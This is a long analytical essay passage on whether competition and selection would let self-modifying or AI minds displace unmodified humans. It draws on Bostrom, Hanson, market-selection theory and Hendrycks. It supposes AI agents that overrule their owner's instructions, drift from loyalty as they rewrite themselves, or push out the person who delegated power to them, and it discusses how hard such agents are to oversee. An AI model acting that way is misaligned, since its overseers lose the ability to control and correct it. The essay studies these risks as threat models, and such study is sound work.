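Even an owner who is happy to step back must make sure her agents still serve her. Christiano described the difficulty in an interview with 80,000 Hours, using the example of an AI that proposes a design for a particle accelerator and defends it with physics no human can follow. The owner can approve the design and see what happens, but that puts her control at risk. If she always refuses what she does not understand, she permanently rules out much of what the AI could do for her, which slows her growth.

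Her instructions involve a similar choice. If she tells her agents to start a car company, her own idea of what is profitable limits their success, while a rival's agents would pick the best business themselves. If she tells them to make money and keep her in control of it, they can pick the best business too, but they must decide what "in control" means in situations she does not understand. If they followed all her mistaken instructions, they would lose to rivals that exploited the mistakes, but if they did what she would want after long reflection, they might overrule what she is asking for now.

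Other AI systems could help her by questioning the plan, explaining parts of it and estimating how well it would work. She could then judge it without understanding all of it, but she would have to trust those systems.

The consequences of misplaced trust can grow. Suppose a founder puts a brilliant outsider in charge of hiring. If the outsider shares the founder's aims, the founder does best to leave them alone. If not, the outsider may hire like-minded people, change how the organisation works and eventually push the founder out. The founder has to find out the outsider's aims before handing over power, when there is the least evidence about them.

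Some aims are also easier to delegate than others. An agent can tell whether it has made money much more easily than whether a child is growing up happy. An owner can partly avoid this problem by delegating only the gathering of resources, which is easy to measure, but the problem returns when she asks her agents to spend those resources on things she cares about.

The unmodified owner's agents must also stay loyal while they rewrite themselves, perhaps through changes as great as all those since life began. Safeguards weakened during ordinary work in Shao and colleagues' experiments, so keeping agents loyal through changes that large would need constant checking. A self-modifying rival must also run checks if it cares what its successors want. In that case, the unmodified owner's only disadvantage is the extra work of supervising from outside with a slower mind.

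### Methods that some minds cannot copy

Loyal agents would not be enough if the winning strategy conflicted with their owner's aims. The most familiar conflicts are moral. An owner who forbids bribery may lose a contract to a rival who bribes the official. Honesty can be profitable because people prefer partners they trust, but it is a handicap when rivals can cheat undetected.

A strategy can also produce what a mind wants to prevent. If the cheapest workers were billions of short-lived minds that suffered, a mind that cared about suffering could match its rivals only by causing more of it. *The Grabby Values Selection Thesis* applies this reasoning to civilisations that spread through space. Almost any aim gives a civilisation some reason to expand, because resources are useful for nearly everything. But agents that value spreading for its own sake will probably expand more, or more efficiently,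 than agents that dislike side effects such as polluting space. A civilisation worried about suffering would also spend time and resources deciding whether to settle other stars and how to do so without causing suffering, while one without that worry could leave immediately.

Human bodies create a different weakness. People need air, food and protection from disease, and in a conflict they might have to retreat to sealed bunkers while their agents fought. Feeding and housing them would use a tiny share of a large fortune. But a software rival could threaten to release an engineered germ, and humans could not make an equivalent threat in return.

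An owner whose agents were winning could still be persuaded to give her fortune to an AI with quite different aims, because some ideas spread more easily than others, whatever their merits. Isolation would protect her, but she would also stop learning from other people. If she kept talking to them, each side would have a reason to become cleverer quickly to influence the other, even if both would rather take their time.

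Less reflective minds may gain by moving first. If two minds can launch probes towards unclaimed stars, the one that spends a century considering what it wants will arrive a century later. The other may get the stars even if launching was a mistake by its own standards. A careful mind could launch at once and send instructions later, but this works only for decisions it can put off, which don't include whether to launch. Minds that are indifferent to value drift also avoid the work of checking their successors.

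Caring about a rival's welfare can also be a weakness, as in this game. A and B are equally capable and compete for control of the world. A values its own victory at 3, B's victory at 2 and a disaster in which both lose at 0. B values its own victory at 3 and anything else at 0. A moves first and can surrender, wait or gamble, with a 60 per cent chance of victory and a 40 per cent chance of disaster. If A waits, B has the same options. If both wait, each has an even chance of winning.

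B would gamble if it got the chance, because gambling is worth 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 to it and waiting only 1.5. A can foresee this, so waiting is worth only 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 to A, compared with 1.8 for gambling and 2 for surrendering. A therefore surrenders immediately. Nobody takes a risk and nothing is wasted, yet B always wins. A can physically do everything B can, but it has more to lose from a disaster, so B's readiness to gamble is more believable. Taylor's symmetry argument does not cover this case because it applies to contests in which whatever one side loses, the other gains.

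In each example the rival happens to lack the relevant weakness. Real rivals might have moral limits of their own, or vulnerable bodies to protect. Showing that some possible mind would have an advantage over unmodified humans is much easier than showing that such a mind will exist and have enough resources to matter. But self-modification makes such a mind more likely, because a mind could remove a scruple that held it back, and selection would then favour its successors.

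### Races that agreement could end, and one that it could not

Many contests leave everyone worse off than necessary. Two countries that fear each other may both build large arsenals, although both would prefer to keep small ones and spend the difference on something else. Neither has an advantage in this contest, and both would gain from a treaty, so they have a reason to make one.

A simple model of a race through space makes the difference between this and a failure of strategy-stealing clearer. Two minds, A and B, each own half of one galaxy and compete for a second. They can burn part of what they own to send more or faster ships, and they divide the second galaxy in proportion to the amounts they burn, a and b. A therefore ends up with

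0.5 − a + a/(a + b)

galaxies. If B wants the same thing as A, each does best to burn 0.25, half of what it owns. They split the second galaxy evenly and finish with 0.75 each. If they had agreed to split it without racing, they would have had 1 each.

Suppose that B is a "locust", the usual name in this debate for a mind that wants only to expand and consume as fast as possible. It values the first galaxy only as fuel, so it burns all of its 0.5. A's best reply is to burn about 0.21. B then takes about 71 per cent of the second galaxy and finishes with 0.71, while A finishes with 0.59. A could copy B and burn everything, which is the strategy that wins the most territory, but it would then finish with only 0.5.

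An agreement might still reduce the waste. B should accept any share above 71 per cent of the second galaxy in return for not racing, and A would gain by offering such a share. But A would get less than 29 per cent, instead of the half it could expect from an ordinary rival. A locust that valued the burning itself would have no reason to agree.

*Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson, 1998) explains how selection could produce locust-like behaviour without anybody planning it. In its model, small craft called seeds fly to distant stars and found colonies, which grow and launch more seeds. Nobody can enforce a claim to an unsettled star, so the first seed to land gets it. If colonists vary enough in what they want, and the process lasts long enough, the colonists at the leading edge will be those that travel at the highest average speed they can sustain. Colonies there grow enormously, but on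 average only one seed from each star survives to found another colony. A colony that kept back resources for other purposes would fall behind.

A decade later, Hanson's *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (2008) considered which personalities would fill such a frontier. Some might strip their surroundings as fast as possible, while others might prefer sustainable development. He thought the mix would depend on how strongly our descendants coordinated during a crucial period. Living things coordinate only locally, within a body or a tribe, and compete on larger scales.

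### How much locusts would take

Defenders of strategy-stealing think that patient minds could do almost as well as locusts in our universe. A patient civilisation would expand at nearly full speed until it had reached the most distant galaxies it could, and only then use its resources for other things. Its probes would have to carry instructions for this later stage, but they would already need vast amounts of information to navigate and build. The instructions might add a billionth to that information and slow the probes by perhaps a trillionth. When the locusts had travelled 10 billion light years, the patient civilisation would be a hundredth of a light year behind, which is less than four days' travel at nearly the speed of light. Chance differences in the distances between stars would affect arrival times far more.

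In an endless universe, even that tiny handicap would eventually be decisive, because the faster probes would surround the slower ones. But the expansion of the universe carries distant galaxies out of reach, so the race eventually ends. As unclaimed galaxies run out, burning more resources wins less territory, and a patient civilisation can stop burning them. Minds with ancestral motivations may lack the great self-control this plan requires, but they would only have to build patience into their probes once.

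Burning more fuel also brings little extra speed. Under special relativity, a probe needs about 3.5 times as much energy to reach 99.9 per cent of the speed of light as to reach 99 per cent. On a journey of 100,000 light years, roughly the width of our galaxy, the faster probe would arrive about 900 years earlier, which is less than 1 per cent sooner.

The available estimates of the loss are personal judgements from online discussions. One participant put the chance that whoever reached resources first could defend them with few resources at about 80 per cent, and inferred that unrestrained locusts would destroy about a fifth of the future's value on average. Another once thought an uncoordinated rush would probably waste most of the galaxy's resources, but lowered the probability to about 30 per cent after looking into the question. This participant noted that Hanson's papers don't estimate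 the share lost. Colonists could use most of the starlight given off during the race and still consume less than a millionth of the galaxy's resources.

Critics reply that a civilisation could spend its resources on more ships, including warships, instead of faster ones. In the two-galaxy model, where extra spending wins extra territory, ordinary rivals burn half of their resources. A civilisation that could turn matter directly into energy, for example with small black holes, could also use far more energy during the race than starlight provides. The most efficient large structures might be easy targets, so defending them would take a lot of resources. All these replies depend on technology that nobody has built, so the size of the loss remains very uncertain.

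Somebody would also have to launch the first probes, which would take a great deal of wealth, and few people would pay for probes that brought them nothing but further expansion. More likely, minds that value growth a little more than their neighbours do would gain ground gradually, generation by generation. On Earth, where nearly everything already has an owner, such minds would gain less by using up resources than at an open frontier, unless they could also take other people's property.

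## How large an advantage must be to displace a rival

A type of mind that grows slightly faster than its rivals gains on them a little at a time, so whether it displaces them depends on the size of the fitness gap and how long the gap lasts. Let A and B be the sizes of two types, measured in minds or in resources, and let g be the gap between their growth rates. If the gap stays the same, then after a time t

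log(A/B) = log(A₀/B₀) + g × t

where A₀ and B₀ are the starting sizes. When type A has 1 per cent of the total, its rivals outnumber it 99 to 1, and the logarithm is about −4.6. When it has 99 per cent, the logarithm is +4.6. Going from one to the other therefore takes a time of about 9.2/g. A type that grows 1 per cent a year faster than its rival needs about 920 years.

The table applies this formula to gaps from earlier examples. Generations last 25 years for the humans and one day for the uploads.

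| Cause of the gap | Gap per generation | Generations | Humans | Uploads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour of 0.5 where 0.8 is best | 0.193 | 48 | 1,200 years | 7 weeks |
| Behaviour of 0.75 where 0.8 is best | 0.007 | 1,300 | 33,000 years | 3.6 years |
| Closing 10 per cent of the distance to a moving optimum instead of all of it | 0.0004 | 23,000 | 570,000 years | 63 years |

A type that grows faster than its rival by a fraction g each year takes about 9.2/g years to go from 1 per cent of the population to 99 per cent, so it displaces the rival only if the competition lasts about that long. If competition ended after a century, the type would need an advantage of about 9.2 per cent a year. The starting share matters less, since a type that begins as one in a million needs only twice as long to reach 99 per cent as one that begins as one in a hundred.

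A small advantage can take a long time to show because of luck. In Lo and Zhao's model, four springs in five are mild and the rest are frosty. A lineage with 80 per cent early seeds gains nearly 7 per cent on a lineage with 75 per cent in each mild spring, and loses 20 per cent to it in each frosty one. The 80 per cent lineage grows faster in the long run, but after 100 springs it still has about a one-in-four chance of having lost ground.

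### When the faster type does not take over

The formula assumes that the gap stays the same as the faster type becomes common, but the gap often shrinks.

Two types that live on different resources each stop growing when their own resource runs out. Suppose there are 900 jobs that fast-copying minds can do, and another 100 that customers want done only by unmodified humans. The fast minds fill their 900 jobs within days and at first make up nearly the whole workforce. But however slowly the humans multiply, they eventually fill the other 100 jobs, and the workforce stays 90 per cent fast minds and 10 per cent humans. The humans keep their share only as long as customers insist on them.

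The type that grows fastest when resources are plentiful can also lose when they are scarce. Suppose one kind of upload copies itself every hour and needs two units of electricity a day, while another copies itself every week and needs one. The first kind will be far more numerous until population growth drives earnings down to 1.5 units a day. After that, the first kind cannot pay for its electricity, while the second can still grow. If Bostrom is right that free copying would push incomes down to subsistence, the cost of running a mind may matter more in the long run than how fast it copies itself. Unmodified minds would benefit only if their ancestral desires were cheap to satisfy.

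The types may also affect each other's success. *Persistence of Bounded Rationality in Financial Markets* (2026) models this for traders who reason well and traders who reason badly. Whether the bad reasoners persist depends on whether each group helps or harms the other, and on how the frictions they face differ. For example, traders who profit from other people's mistakes gain less when few people make them.

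If property is secure, the slower type can keep what it has while its share of the total falls, which is the milder sense of "outcompeted". The slower type may do better if it owns what the faster type needs. Suppose modified minds rent all their computers from unmodified people. If competition between copies drives their wages down to the rent, the copies save nothing, however fast they multiply, and the owners collect the whole surplus. The owners' wealth then grows at the rate of return on computers, minus the share they spend. Modified minds can overtake them only by becoming owners too, and the result then depends on who saves more and who invests better.

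### Who keeps their wealth in a market

Economists have long argued about whether markets transfer wealth from poor decision-makers to good ones. Around 1950, critics pointed out that managers lack the information to know which choices would maximise profit. Armen Alchian, Stephen Enke and Milton Friedman replied that this hardly mattered, because firms that happened to act like profit-maximisers would grow and the others would run out of money. *Market Selection and Asset Pricing* (Blume and Easley 2008) reviews the later work on this idea. A 1999 result by Prajit Dutta and Roy Radner counts against its simplest version. They showed that firms that maximise the expected value of their payments to owners will almost surely fail eventually, whereas firms that follow some other rules have a chance of lasting forever.

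The theory is clearer for investors. Suppose each year is either mild or frosty, and people can buy claims that pay out only in a mild year or only in a frosty one. Economists call such markets complete because people can bet on every possible outcome. Each investor spends a fixed share of their wealth and divides the rest between the two claims according to how likely they think each outcome is. Investors' wealth then grows and shrinks exactly as the lineages of seeds do. If four years in five are mild, the wealth of someone who thinks the chance is 75 per cent has a log growth rate 0.007 a year lower, on average, than that of someone who knows it is 80 per cent. Prices are an average of everyone's beliefs, weighted by wealth, so they move towards the beliefs of the best forecasters.

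Alvaro Sandroni proved in 2000 that if some investors forecast correctly and everyone is equally patient, only those who forecast correctly in the long run survive. Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, extended this to any economy with complete markets and a limit on total wealth. When the chances are the same every year, each person has a survival index:

survival index = log β − I

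β measures patience, the value a person puts on consumption next year relative to the same consumption this year. I measures how far the person's beliefs are from the truth, using the same formula as growth regret. Anyone with a lower index than someone else eventually has almost nothing.

A patient person with slightly wrong beliefs can therefore displace a better forecaster. Suppose one investor knows that the chance of a mild year is 80 per cent and has a β of 0.95, while another thinks it is 75 per cent and has a β of 0.96. The second investor has the higher index, −0.048 against −0.051, and so eventually displaces the first. The gap is about 0.0035 a year, so going from 1 to 99 per cent of their combined wealth would take about 2,600 years.

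The index leaves out attitudes to risk because they affect how quickly a person's consumption falls towards zero, but not whether it does. In an efficient market, differences in patience and accuracy steadily raise the value one person places on an extra unit of consumption relative to the value another places on it. Total consumption is limited, so this ratio can rise forever only if the first person's consumption falls towards zero.

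Traders who underestimate risk can also earn more on average than cautious ones and still lose nearly everything in the long run, like the lineage whose seeds all sprout early. Some economists have suggested that a few lucky risk-takers could keep the group going. Blume and Easley show that this works only in an infinitely large group, because any finite group's share of wealth eventually shrinks to almost nothing. If a billion copies of one mind gambled separately, they might prosper for a very long time before their share shrank that far. They could prevent the decline by pooling their winnings after each bet, since independent gains and losses nearly cancel out in a large group.

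### When the survival index fails

The result changes if total wealth grows without limit. In the simplest case that Blume and Easley examine, the index becomes

survival index = log β − I − γ × G

where G is the growth rate of the economy and γ is usually called risk aversion. Blume and Easley think that name misleading here, because γ matters through people's willingness to consume much less now than later. Somebody with a high γ who expects to be rich wants to enjoy some of that wealth today. In an economy that grows by 2 per cent a year, having a γ of 2 instead of 1 costs 0.02 a year, nearly three times as much as the wrong belief about mild years. If the economy doubled every month, people with a γ of 1 could go from 1 to 99 per cent of all consumption in about 20 months at the expense of people with a γ of 2. An ancestral wish to enjoy good times as they arrive could therefore become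 very costly in a fast-growing economy.

*Natural Selection in Financial Markets* (Yan, 2008) uses realistic values in its calculations and finds that selection against wrong beliefs is "excessively slow" when investors share the same preferences. If preferences differ even slightly, an investor whose beliefs are persistently far from the truth can come to dominate the market.

Incomplete markets can also reward mistakes. In one of Blume and Easley's examples, two people can invest in only one asset, which doubles their money each period. One knows this, while the other expects it to triple and so saves more. Both get the same return, so the optimist becomes richer. If they begin with equal wealth, the person with correct beliefs has less than 3 per cent of their combined wealth nine periods later. With complete markets, the better-informed person could bet against the optimist and win. Removing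 a bias from a mind is therefore not always an advantage, because optimism may compensate for impatience.

The original theorems take people's ways of forming beliefs as given. *Markets with Heterogeneous Agents* (Easley, Kolumbus and Tardos, 2025) compares different ways of learning, which is closer to a contest between minds that adapt. It defines an investor's regret as the growth lost compared with the best fixed strategy in hindsight. The logarithm of the ratio between two investors' wealth then changes by exactly the difference between their regrets. An investor survives only if its regret never exceeds any rival's by more than a fixed amount, so a better learner can drive out a good one.

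Suppose one investor starts with a short list of possible probabilities that includes the right one, and another considers every probability from 0 to 1. Both end up with almost perfect forecasts, and the gap between their growth rates falls towards zero. The second investor still keeps falling further behind, and after 10,000 rounds its wealth relative to the first's is roughly a hundredth of what it was at the start. But if even the closest probability on the first investor's list is slightly wrong, the first eventually loses nearly everything to the second. Small random errors in updating beliefs can have the same effect.

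A change in conditions can be even more harmful to a mind that has become certain. Suppose an investor considers only two possibilities, that mild years happen 40 or 60 per cent of the time, and sees 1,000 rounds in which the true figure is 40. If the figure then changes to 60, the investor needs about another 1,000 rounds to recover, by which time a rival that adjusted at once would have gained on it by a factor of about 10^35. Easley and colleagues propose updating beliefs in a way that never quite rules out any possibility. If the investor had never let the weight on the other possibility fall below one in a thousand, it would need only about 85 rounds to recover, and its rival would gain by a factor of about a thousand. A self-modifying mind that fitted itself perfectly to current conditions and discarded its other beliefs could similarly lose to one that kept some of them.

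### Which ancestral motivations are costly

On this account, the disadvantageous traits are impatience and whatever makes people believe false things, such as wishful thinking or loyalty to the beliefs of friends. The index has no term for what people enjoy, so someone who spends 2 per cent of their wealth a year on music does as well as someone who spends 2 per cent on anything else. Raising children counts as spending in these models, although it increases the number of descendants, so a lineage with the desire to care for children could gain in numbers while losing in wealth.

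In *Long Views Are Competitive*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson predicts that our descendants will take much longer views than we do. He notes that a firm with slightly higher costs than its rivals can be fairly sure of surviving the next year, but not decades. He thinks people neglect the distant future partly because each child carries only half of a parent's genes and so counts for only half as much. If that were the only source of impatience, people would halve the value they place on resources for each generation of delay, a discount of about 2.8 per cent a year. A mind that made exact copies of itself would have no such reason to discount the future. If its wealth grew 2.8 per cent a year faster than its rivals', its share of the total would take about 330 years to rise from 1 to 99 per cent.

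Impatience would cost an upload far more if it thought faster than a human. If it ran a thousand times as fast and kept a human habit of spending 2 per cent of its wealth per year of experience, it would spend 2 per cent about every nine hours. Its wealth would shrink even if its investments doubled every month. Fast uploads would gain much more than humans from editing their impatience, although they might get the same benefit from a trust that limited their spending.

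The theorems describe investors who live forever, face the same prices and are too small to influence them. None of these investors steals or earns more from the same asset by being cleverer. Real self-modifiers might do both, so the theorems probably understate their advantages. The theorems still show that markets need not favour a desire for descendants.

### Farmers and foragers

The spread of farming is a well-documented case of one way of life displacing another. Assadi cites it as a change that almost nobody would have chosen, because early farmers had poor health. In his account, foragers had to move away, die or take up farming. Ancient DNA can show how many did each.

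Farmers descended from people in Anatolia (now in Turkey) had reached the Balkans by about 8,700 years ago and Denmark by about 5,900 years ago. They advanced roughly 1,600 kilometres in that time, or a little over half a kilometre a year. *Modeling the European Neolithic expansion suggests predominant within-group mating* compares explanations for this advance using equations for the spread of a growing population and simulations of individuals. The best explanation is that farmers migrated and replaced the foragers, with a minimal contribution from foragers who learned to farm.

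The first farmers did not completely replace Europe's foragers, whose ancestry survived across much of the continent as a minority share and later recovered somewhat. In *Local increases in admixture with hunter-gatherers followed the initial expansion*, Tsoupas, Reyna-Blanco and colleagues (2025) combined simulations with DNA from 67 prehistoric people and found that mixing with foragers increased in some places after the first farmers had arrived.

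Denmark's own foragers left much less ancestry. According to *100 ancient genomes show repeated population turnovers in Neolithic Denmark*, the incoming farmers already had some forager ancestry from elsewhere, but ancestry from the local foragers appears only late and in small amounts. One exception is Dragsholm Man, who lived at about the time farming arrived. He had local ancestry but ate a farmer's diet and was buried with objects from the farming culture. Another population largely replaced the farmers about a thousand years later.

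The case supports the claim that a modest growth advantage can displace a rival even if it makes individuals worse off. If farmers took 500 years to go from 1 to 99 per cent of the people in a region, they needed a growth advantage of only about 1.8 per cent a year. The case also gives reason to doubt that the slower-growing type can simply copy the winners. Foragers could learn to farm, as Dragsholm Man did, but few seem to have done so before farmers took their land.

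The analogy is weaker in other respects. Farmers and foragers had the same ancestral motivations, so the case shows that practices can spread through replacement, but not that new motives can. Foragers had no court to protect their land. Unmodified humans today own nearly everything, and they could grow richer from other minds' work if their property rights held. Forager ancestry survived because the two groups had children together, and there may be no equivalent for humans and software.

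### Unclaimed resources

Property rights protect only what somebody already owns. In Hanson's *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, where the first seed to land at a star keeps it, the frontier goes to the lineage with the highest speed it can sustain. To calculate that speed, let x be the distance a seed travels, v its speed, and T the time from one landing to the next. The number of new colonies that each colony founds is then

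N = R(T − x/v) / (C × A)

where R is the resources a colony has gathered by the time it launches, C is the cost of a seed, and A is the number of seeds it must launch for one to survive the journey. The average speed of the lineage is x/T, and the highest sustainable speed is the highest x/T for which N is at least 1. Hanson reasons that if N were greater than 1 at the frontier, some colonies could launch a little sooner, accept slower growth in numbers and pull ahead of the rest.

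Suppose stars are 10 light years apart and seeds travel at half the speed of light, so each journey takes 20 years. A colony starts with one unit of resources and doubles them every ten years. Each seed takes one unit to build, and only one in a thousand survives. The colony needs about 100 years to gather enough resources for a thousand seeds, so its lineage moves 10 light years every 120 years. If it launched ten years earlier, the lineage would move faster but would halve in number at each step and soon die out. If it launched ten years later, the lineage would double at each step but fall behind.

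Suppose one lineage spends half of each colony's resources on music, so it must wait ten more years before each launch. After 1,000 light years, it is 1,000 years behind, and others already own the stars there. It still owns every star it settled.

Much smaller differences are enough over longer distances. A lineage that spent 1 per cent of its resources on music would lose only about seven weeks at each star, but after crossing the 100,000 light years of our galaxy it would be about 120 light years behind the frontier, far more than the distance between neighbouring stars. As a rough rule, a lineage loses the race when it falls behind by more than the spacing between stars. Across our galaxy, that takes a delay of about one part in 20,000 of the journey time. This is why an advantage of a trillionth, the limit to which patient civilisations hope to hold the locusts, would make so little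 difference.

Selection at the frontier would also favour extremely tough seeds. If a seed is twice as good at surviving each light year, the number of launches needed for one to arrive falls to its square root, from 1,000 to about 32 in the example, so colonists would be willing to spend about 32 times as much on each seed. Hanson also finds that colonists would be infinitely patient about investments that keep up with the wave of colonisation. Markets and frontiers both favour patience, but frontier colonists also have to spend nearly everything on the next launch. He suggests that similar reasoning applies to companies moving into new kinds of products and designs, where, as in space, nobody owns the territory in advance.

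Those who hold the frontier at the start have a lasting advantage. A reader commenting on a post on the blog Reflective Disequilibrium (2012) accepts that patient minds could end up with much of space, provided they controlled a large share of the frontier at the beginning. Hanson's model also suggests that, if the risk of losing a seed is the same at every point of the journey, colonists like those at the frontier would wait to launch until growth at home had begun to slow. The slower contest over wealth on Earth might therefore decide who sends the first seeds.

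## Whether rules or defences could halt the contest

The argument's sixth premise is that nothing halts the contest before the fitter minds displace their rivals. Minds with only a small fitness advantage can take thousands of years to do this, so somebody may have time to intervene. If a law made the fitter way of life unprofitable, or a defence let slower minds ignore faster ones, unmodified minds might survive even if the other five premises were true.

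### Changing which traits pay

Bostrom asked what people could do if competition was going to eliminate conscious minds that spend time on things like friendship and art. He saw only two options, which were to stop fitter variants from arising or to change conditions so that the minds people valued became the fitter ones. He thought prevention would fail because some people would already copy themselves without limit and more such minds would keep appearing. That left changing the conditions, which he did not regard as protecting the unfit, because laws and institutions already influence which kinds of people and organisations multiply.

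The crudest policy would be to ban the fitter kinds of mind. Bostrom thought this would be wasteful, since many of them would be harmless and some very useful. He preferred to tax them and subsidise the others. Suppose that modified minds' wealth grows by 5 per cent a year and unmodified minds' wealth by 3 per cent, and a government wants unmodified minds to keep a tenth of all wealth. It could tax modified minds 0.2 per cent of their wealth each year, which would pay for a subsidy worth 1.8 per cent of unmodified minds' wealth. Both groups' wealth would then grow at 4.8 per cent, and their shares would stay the same. If unmodified minds were to keep half, the tax would have to be 1 per cent, and both groups' wealth would grow at 4 per cent.

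People who value unmodified minds could also voluntarily pay to preserve them, but Bostrom expected them to pay too little. If a million people want such minds to exist in the distant future, each knows that their contribution will make almost no difference, so they may all spend their money on something else, even though they would all have preferred a shared fund. He also doubted that property would always be safe, because powerful minds might steal it or persuade governments to pass laws in their favour.

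### Whether only a singleton could keep this up

A country with this policy would compete with countries without it. A neighbour where modified minds owned all the wealth would grow at 5 per cent a year. Starting from equal wealth, the neighbour would own 99 per cent of the two countries' combined wealth after about 2,300 years if the first country protected a tenth share for unmodified minds, and after about 460 years if it protected a half. If both economies grew a thousand times as fast, these times would fall to about 2.3 years and less than six months. Modified minds could also move abroad to avoid the tax.

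Bostrom concluded that only a singleton could control evolution, because it would have no outside competitors to overtake it if it grew slowly. A singleton could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine, a stable alliance of leading powers or a shared moral code that people reliably enforced. It could leave most of its inhabitants' lives alone.

His discussion of war complicates this conclusion. He thought each side would probably contain both efficient and less efficient minds, rather than one kind fighting the other. Suppose that two coalitions each have 45 per cent of the world's strength and unmodified minds have the other 10 per cent. Both coalitions would badly want the unmodified minds' support, so those minds could demand protection for it. If advanced minds can commit themselves permanently to an alliance, the winners would have to keep this promise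 after the war.

So unmodified minds might survive without anyone setting out to build a singleton. But Bostrom pointed out that the winning alliance would itself be a singleton, and would still need to stop fitter minds inside it from undermining the agreement. If neither coalition won, selection would continue between them, and the one that devoted fewer resources to protecting unmodified minds would tend to grow faster. The bargain also depends on when the war happens. Unmodified minds with a tenth of the world's strength could demand a great deal, but if they had fallen to a thousandth, few would need their help.

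A singleton that expanded into space would have to control colonies too far away to supervise. Bostrom suggested giving every colonist a basic desire to obey the singleton's laws, including a law that its successors must have the same desire. Checks would improve over time so that the chance of a defection approached zero, which would require them to improve faster than the number of colonists grew. For example, a singleton might send out 1,000 probes whose number doubles each generation, each with a one-in-a-million chance of defecting initially. If that chance halves every generation, there will probably be a defection within about 1,000 generations. If it falls by three-quarters every generation, the chance that any probe ever defects is only about 0.2 per cent.

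### Other ways to escape competition

Assadi argues that an evolutionary future, in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen, is hard to avoid without a world government, strong multilateral coordination or a strong defensive advantage. For a future to count as chosen, people must have been able to choose it beforehand, as he explained in Hear This Idea's *Guive Assadi on Whether Humanity Will Choose Its Future*. Minds that competition had shaped to love work might be pleased with their lives, but that would not mean anyone had chosen for minds to become like that.

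A world government could use its monopoly on force to ban advantageous practices that people did not want. Countries might gradually give up power to international bodies, but those bodies rarely have much force behind them. The International Atomic Energy Agency, for example, can withhold help with nuclear power from a country it believes is building weapons, but it cannot invade. One country might instead conquer the rest. Britain's share of world output rose from about 1 to 15 per cent with the industrial revolution, and Assadi notes that a similar acceleration today might take a country from 15 to 95 per cent. But no state has ever ruled the whole world, and a world state that lasted a million years before breaking up would only have postponed the contest.

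Coordination can work without a government. In the 1970s, fishers in Alanya, Turkey, limited the number of licences, drew lots for fishing spots and moved along one spot each day. They enforced these rules themselves. Countries have also agreed to limit CFCs, chemicals that damage the ozone layer, and have done so. An agreement not to create fitter minds would be harder to enforce, because one hidden violation could start a fast-growing lineage.

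Assadi suggests that technology could make such agreements more reliable. Countries could deposit money that they would lose if they broke a treaty, or jointly build machines to enforce it. But each side would have to be sure that the other had not tampered with the machines. In 2015 a programming contest asked entrants to write innocent-looking software for nuclear inspections that would let a country cheat. The winning program could mistake an object with very little nuclear material for a warhead, so a country could get credit for dismantling weapons it still had. Some writers expect advanced AIs to solve this problem by showing one another their code, but Assadi points out that the workings of a large neural network may be as hard to read as those of a brain.

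A strong defence could let a community live as it liked without persuading anyone else, which is an exception to Bostrom's claim that local rules must fail. Hunter-gatherers on the Andaman Islands kept their way of life partly because farmers did not yet have ships that could reach them. In tens of billions of years, the expansion of the universe will cut groups of galaxies off from one another, which may protect whoever holds them by then. A country that nobody could conquer could keep its taxes and subsidies indefinitely, but its share of the world's wealth would still fall, so it would be outcompeted in the milder sense though not the harsher one.

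### A lower bound on the danger

If competition will decide the future whenever all three of these protections are missing, then the probability of an evolutionary future is at least

P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defence, given neither)

This is a lower bound because a protection might exist without being used well. For example, a world government might allow the competition to continue. Assadi does not propose specific probabilities, so those in the table are only illustrations.

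| View | Chance of world government | Chance of coordination without it | Chance of defence without either | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubtful | 10% | 20% | 20% | 58% |
| Undecided | 50% | 50% | 50% | 12.5% |
| Confident | 80% | 80% | 80% | 0.8% |

Even somebody who thinks each protection is as likely as not should therefore put the chance of an evolutionary future at 12.5 per cent or more, assuming that humanity survives and keeps control of AI. A 20 per cent chance that it does not would lower this minimum to 10 per cent.

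The result depends on competition being decisive without these protections, which critics of the fifth premise dispute. If patient owners can match their rivals by employing loyal agents, their values could survive without a government, treaty or special defence. The calculation also covers every kind of unchosen future, including one in which nobody modifies their motives but competition between countries ruins the environment, so it is not a lower bound on the chance that self-modifying minds will displace unmodified ones. It does show that anyone confident of avoiding an unchosen future needs either great confidence in at least one of the protections or a good reason to think that competition would be harmless.

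### The dangers of stopping selection

In an Overcoming Bias essay on evolved values, Hanson accepts that a civilisation could prevent selection from reshaping its values, but only by stopping evolution or slowing it almost to a halt. This would require a strong government over the whole civilisation, and it would work only until that civilisation met expanding aliens. He thinks the drawbacks are too great, because a society that resisted change in a changing universe would risk slow decay while it kept its old values.

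Elsewhere Hanson points out that organisms, firms, legal systems and software seem to decay with age. New ones usually replace them, but nothing outside a world government could replace it. The economist Bryan Caplan, whom Assadi quotes, fears that a global totalitarian state could stagnate without falling behind any rival, and that stagnation would help it stay in power. Bostrom also acknowledged that a singleton could permanently oppress the whole world.

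Under Bostrom's proposal, however, a singleton could permit new ways of living and intervene later if one of them threatened its constitution. Assadi notes that businesses could still compete for customers, and politicians for votes, in a future that people had chosen. Such competition might replace failing companies and leaders, though not a failing constitution. Error correction can preserve a record of the founders' values, but it cannot make a government good at handling problems the founders did not foresee.

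Hanson observes that selection continues under any government, by favouring those who win its support. This is a more serious problem for Bostrom's taxes and subsidies. In the earlier example, a modified mind that passed itself off as unmodified would avoid the tax and collect the subsidy, so its wealth would grow by 6.8 per cent a year while everyone else's grew by 4.8 per cent. If such impostors began with a millionth of all wealth, they would own about 1 per cent after some 460 years. The policy would stay effective only if officials improved at detecting impostors as quickly as impostors improved at hiding, or if officials could inspect minds directly.

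### Whether selection governs designed minds

These remedies would matter more if selection shaped artificial minds as it shaped animals, and the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that it would. According to the biologist Richard Lewontin, natural selection occurs when individuals differ, the differences affect how well they survive and multiply, and offspring inherit them. Hendrycks argued that AI systems in a competitive economy would meet all three conditions and that the selfish and dominant ones would prevail. Kinship and mutual benefit support altruism in animals, but he thought they would give advanced AIs little reason to help humans. He cautioned, however, that pursuing individual power to the extreme can reduce fitness.

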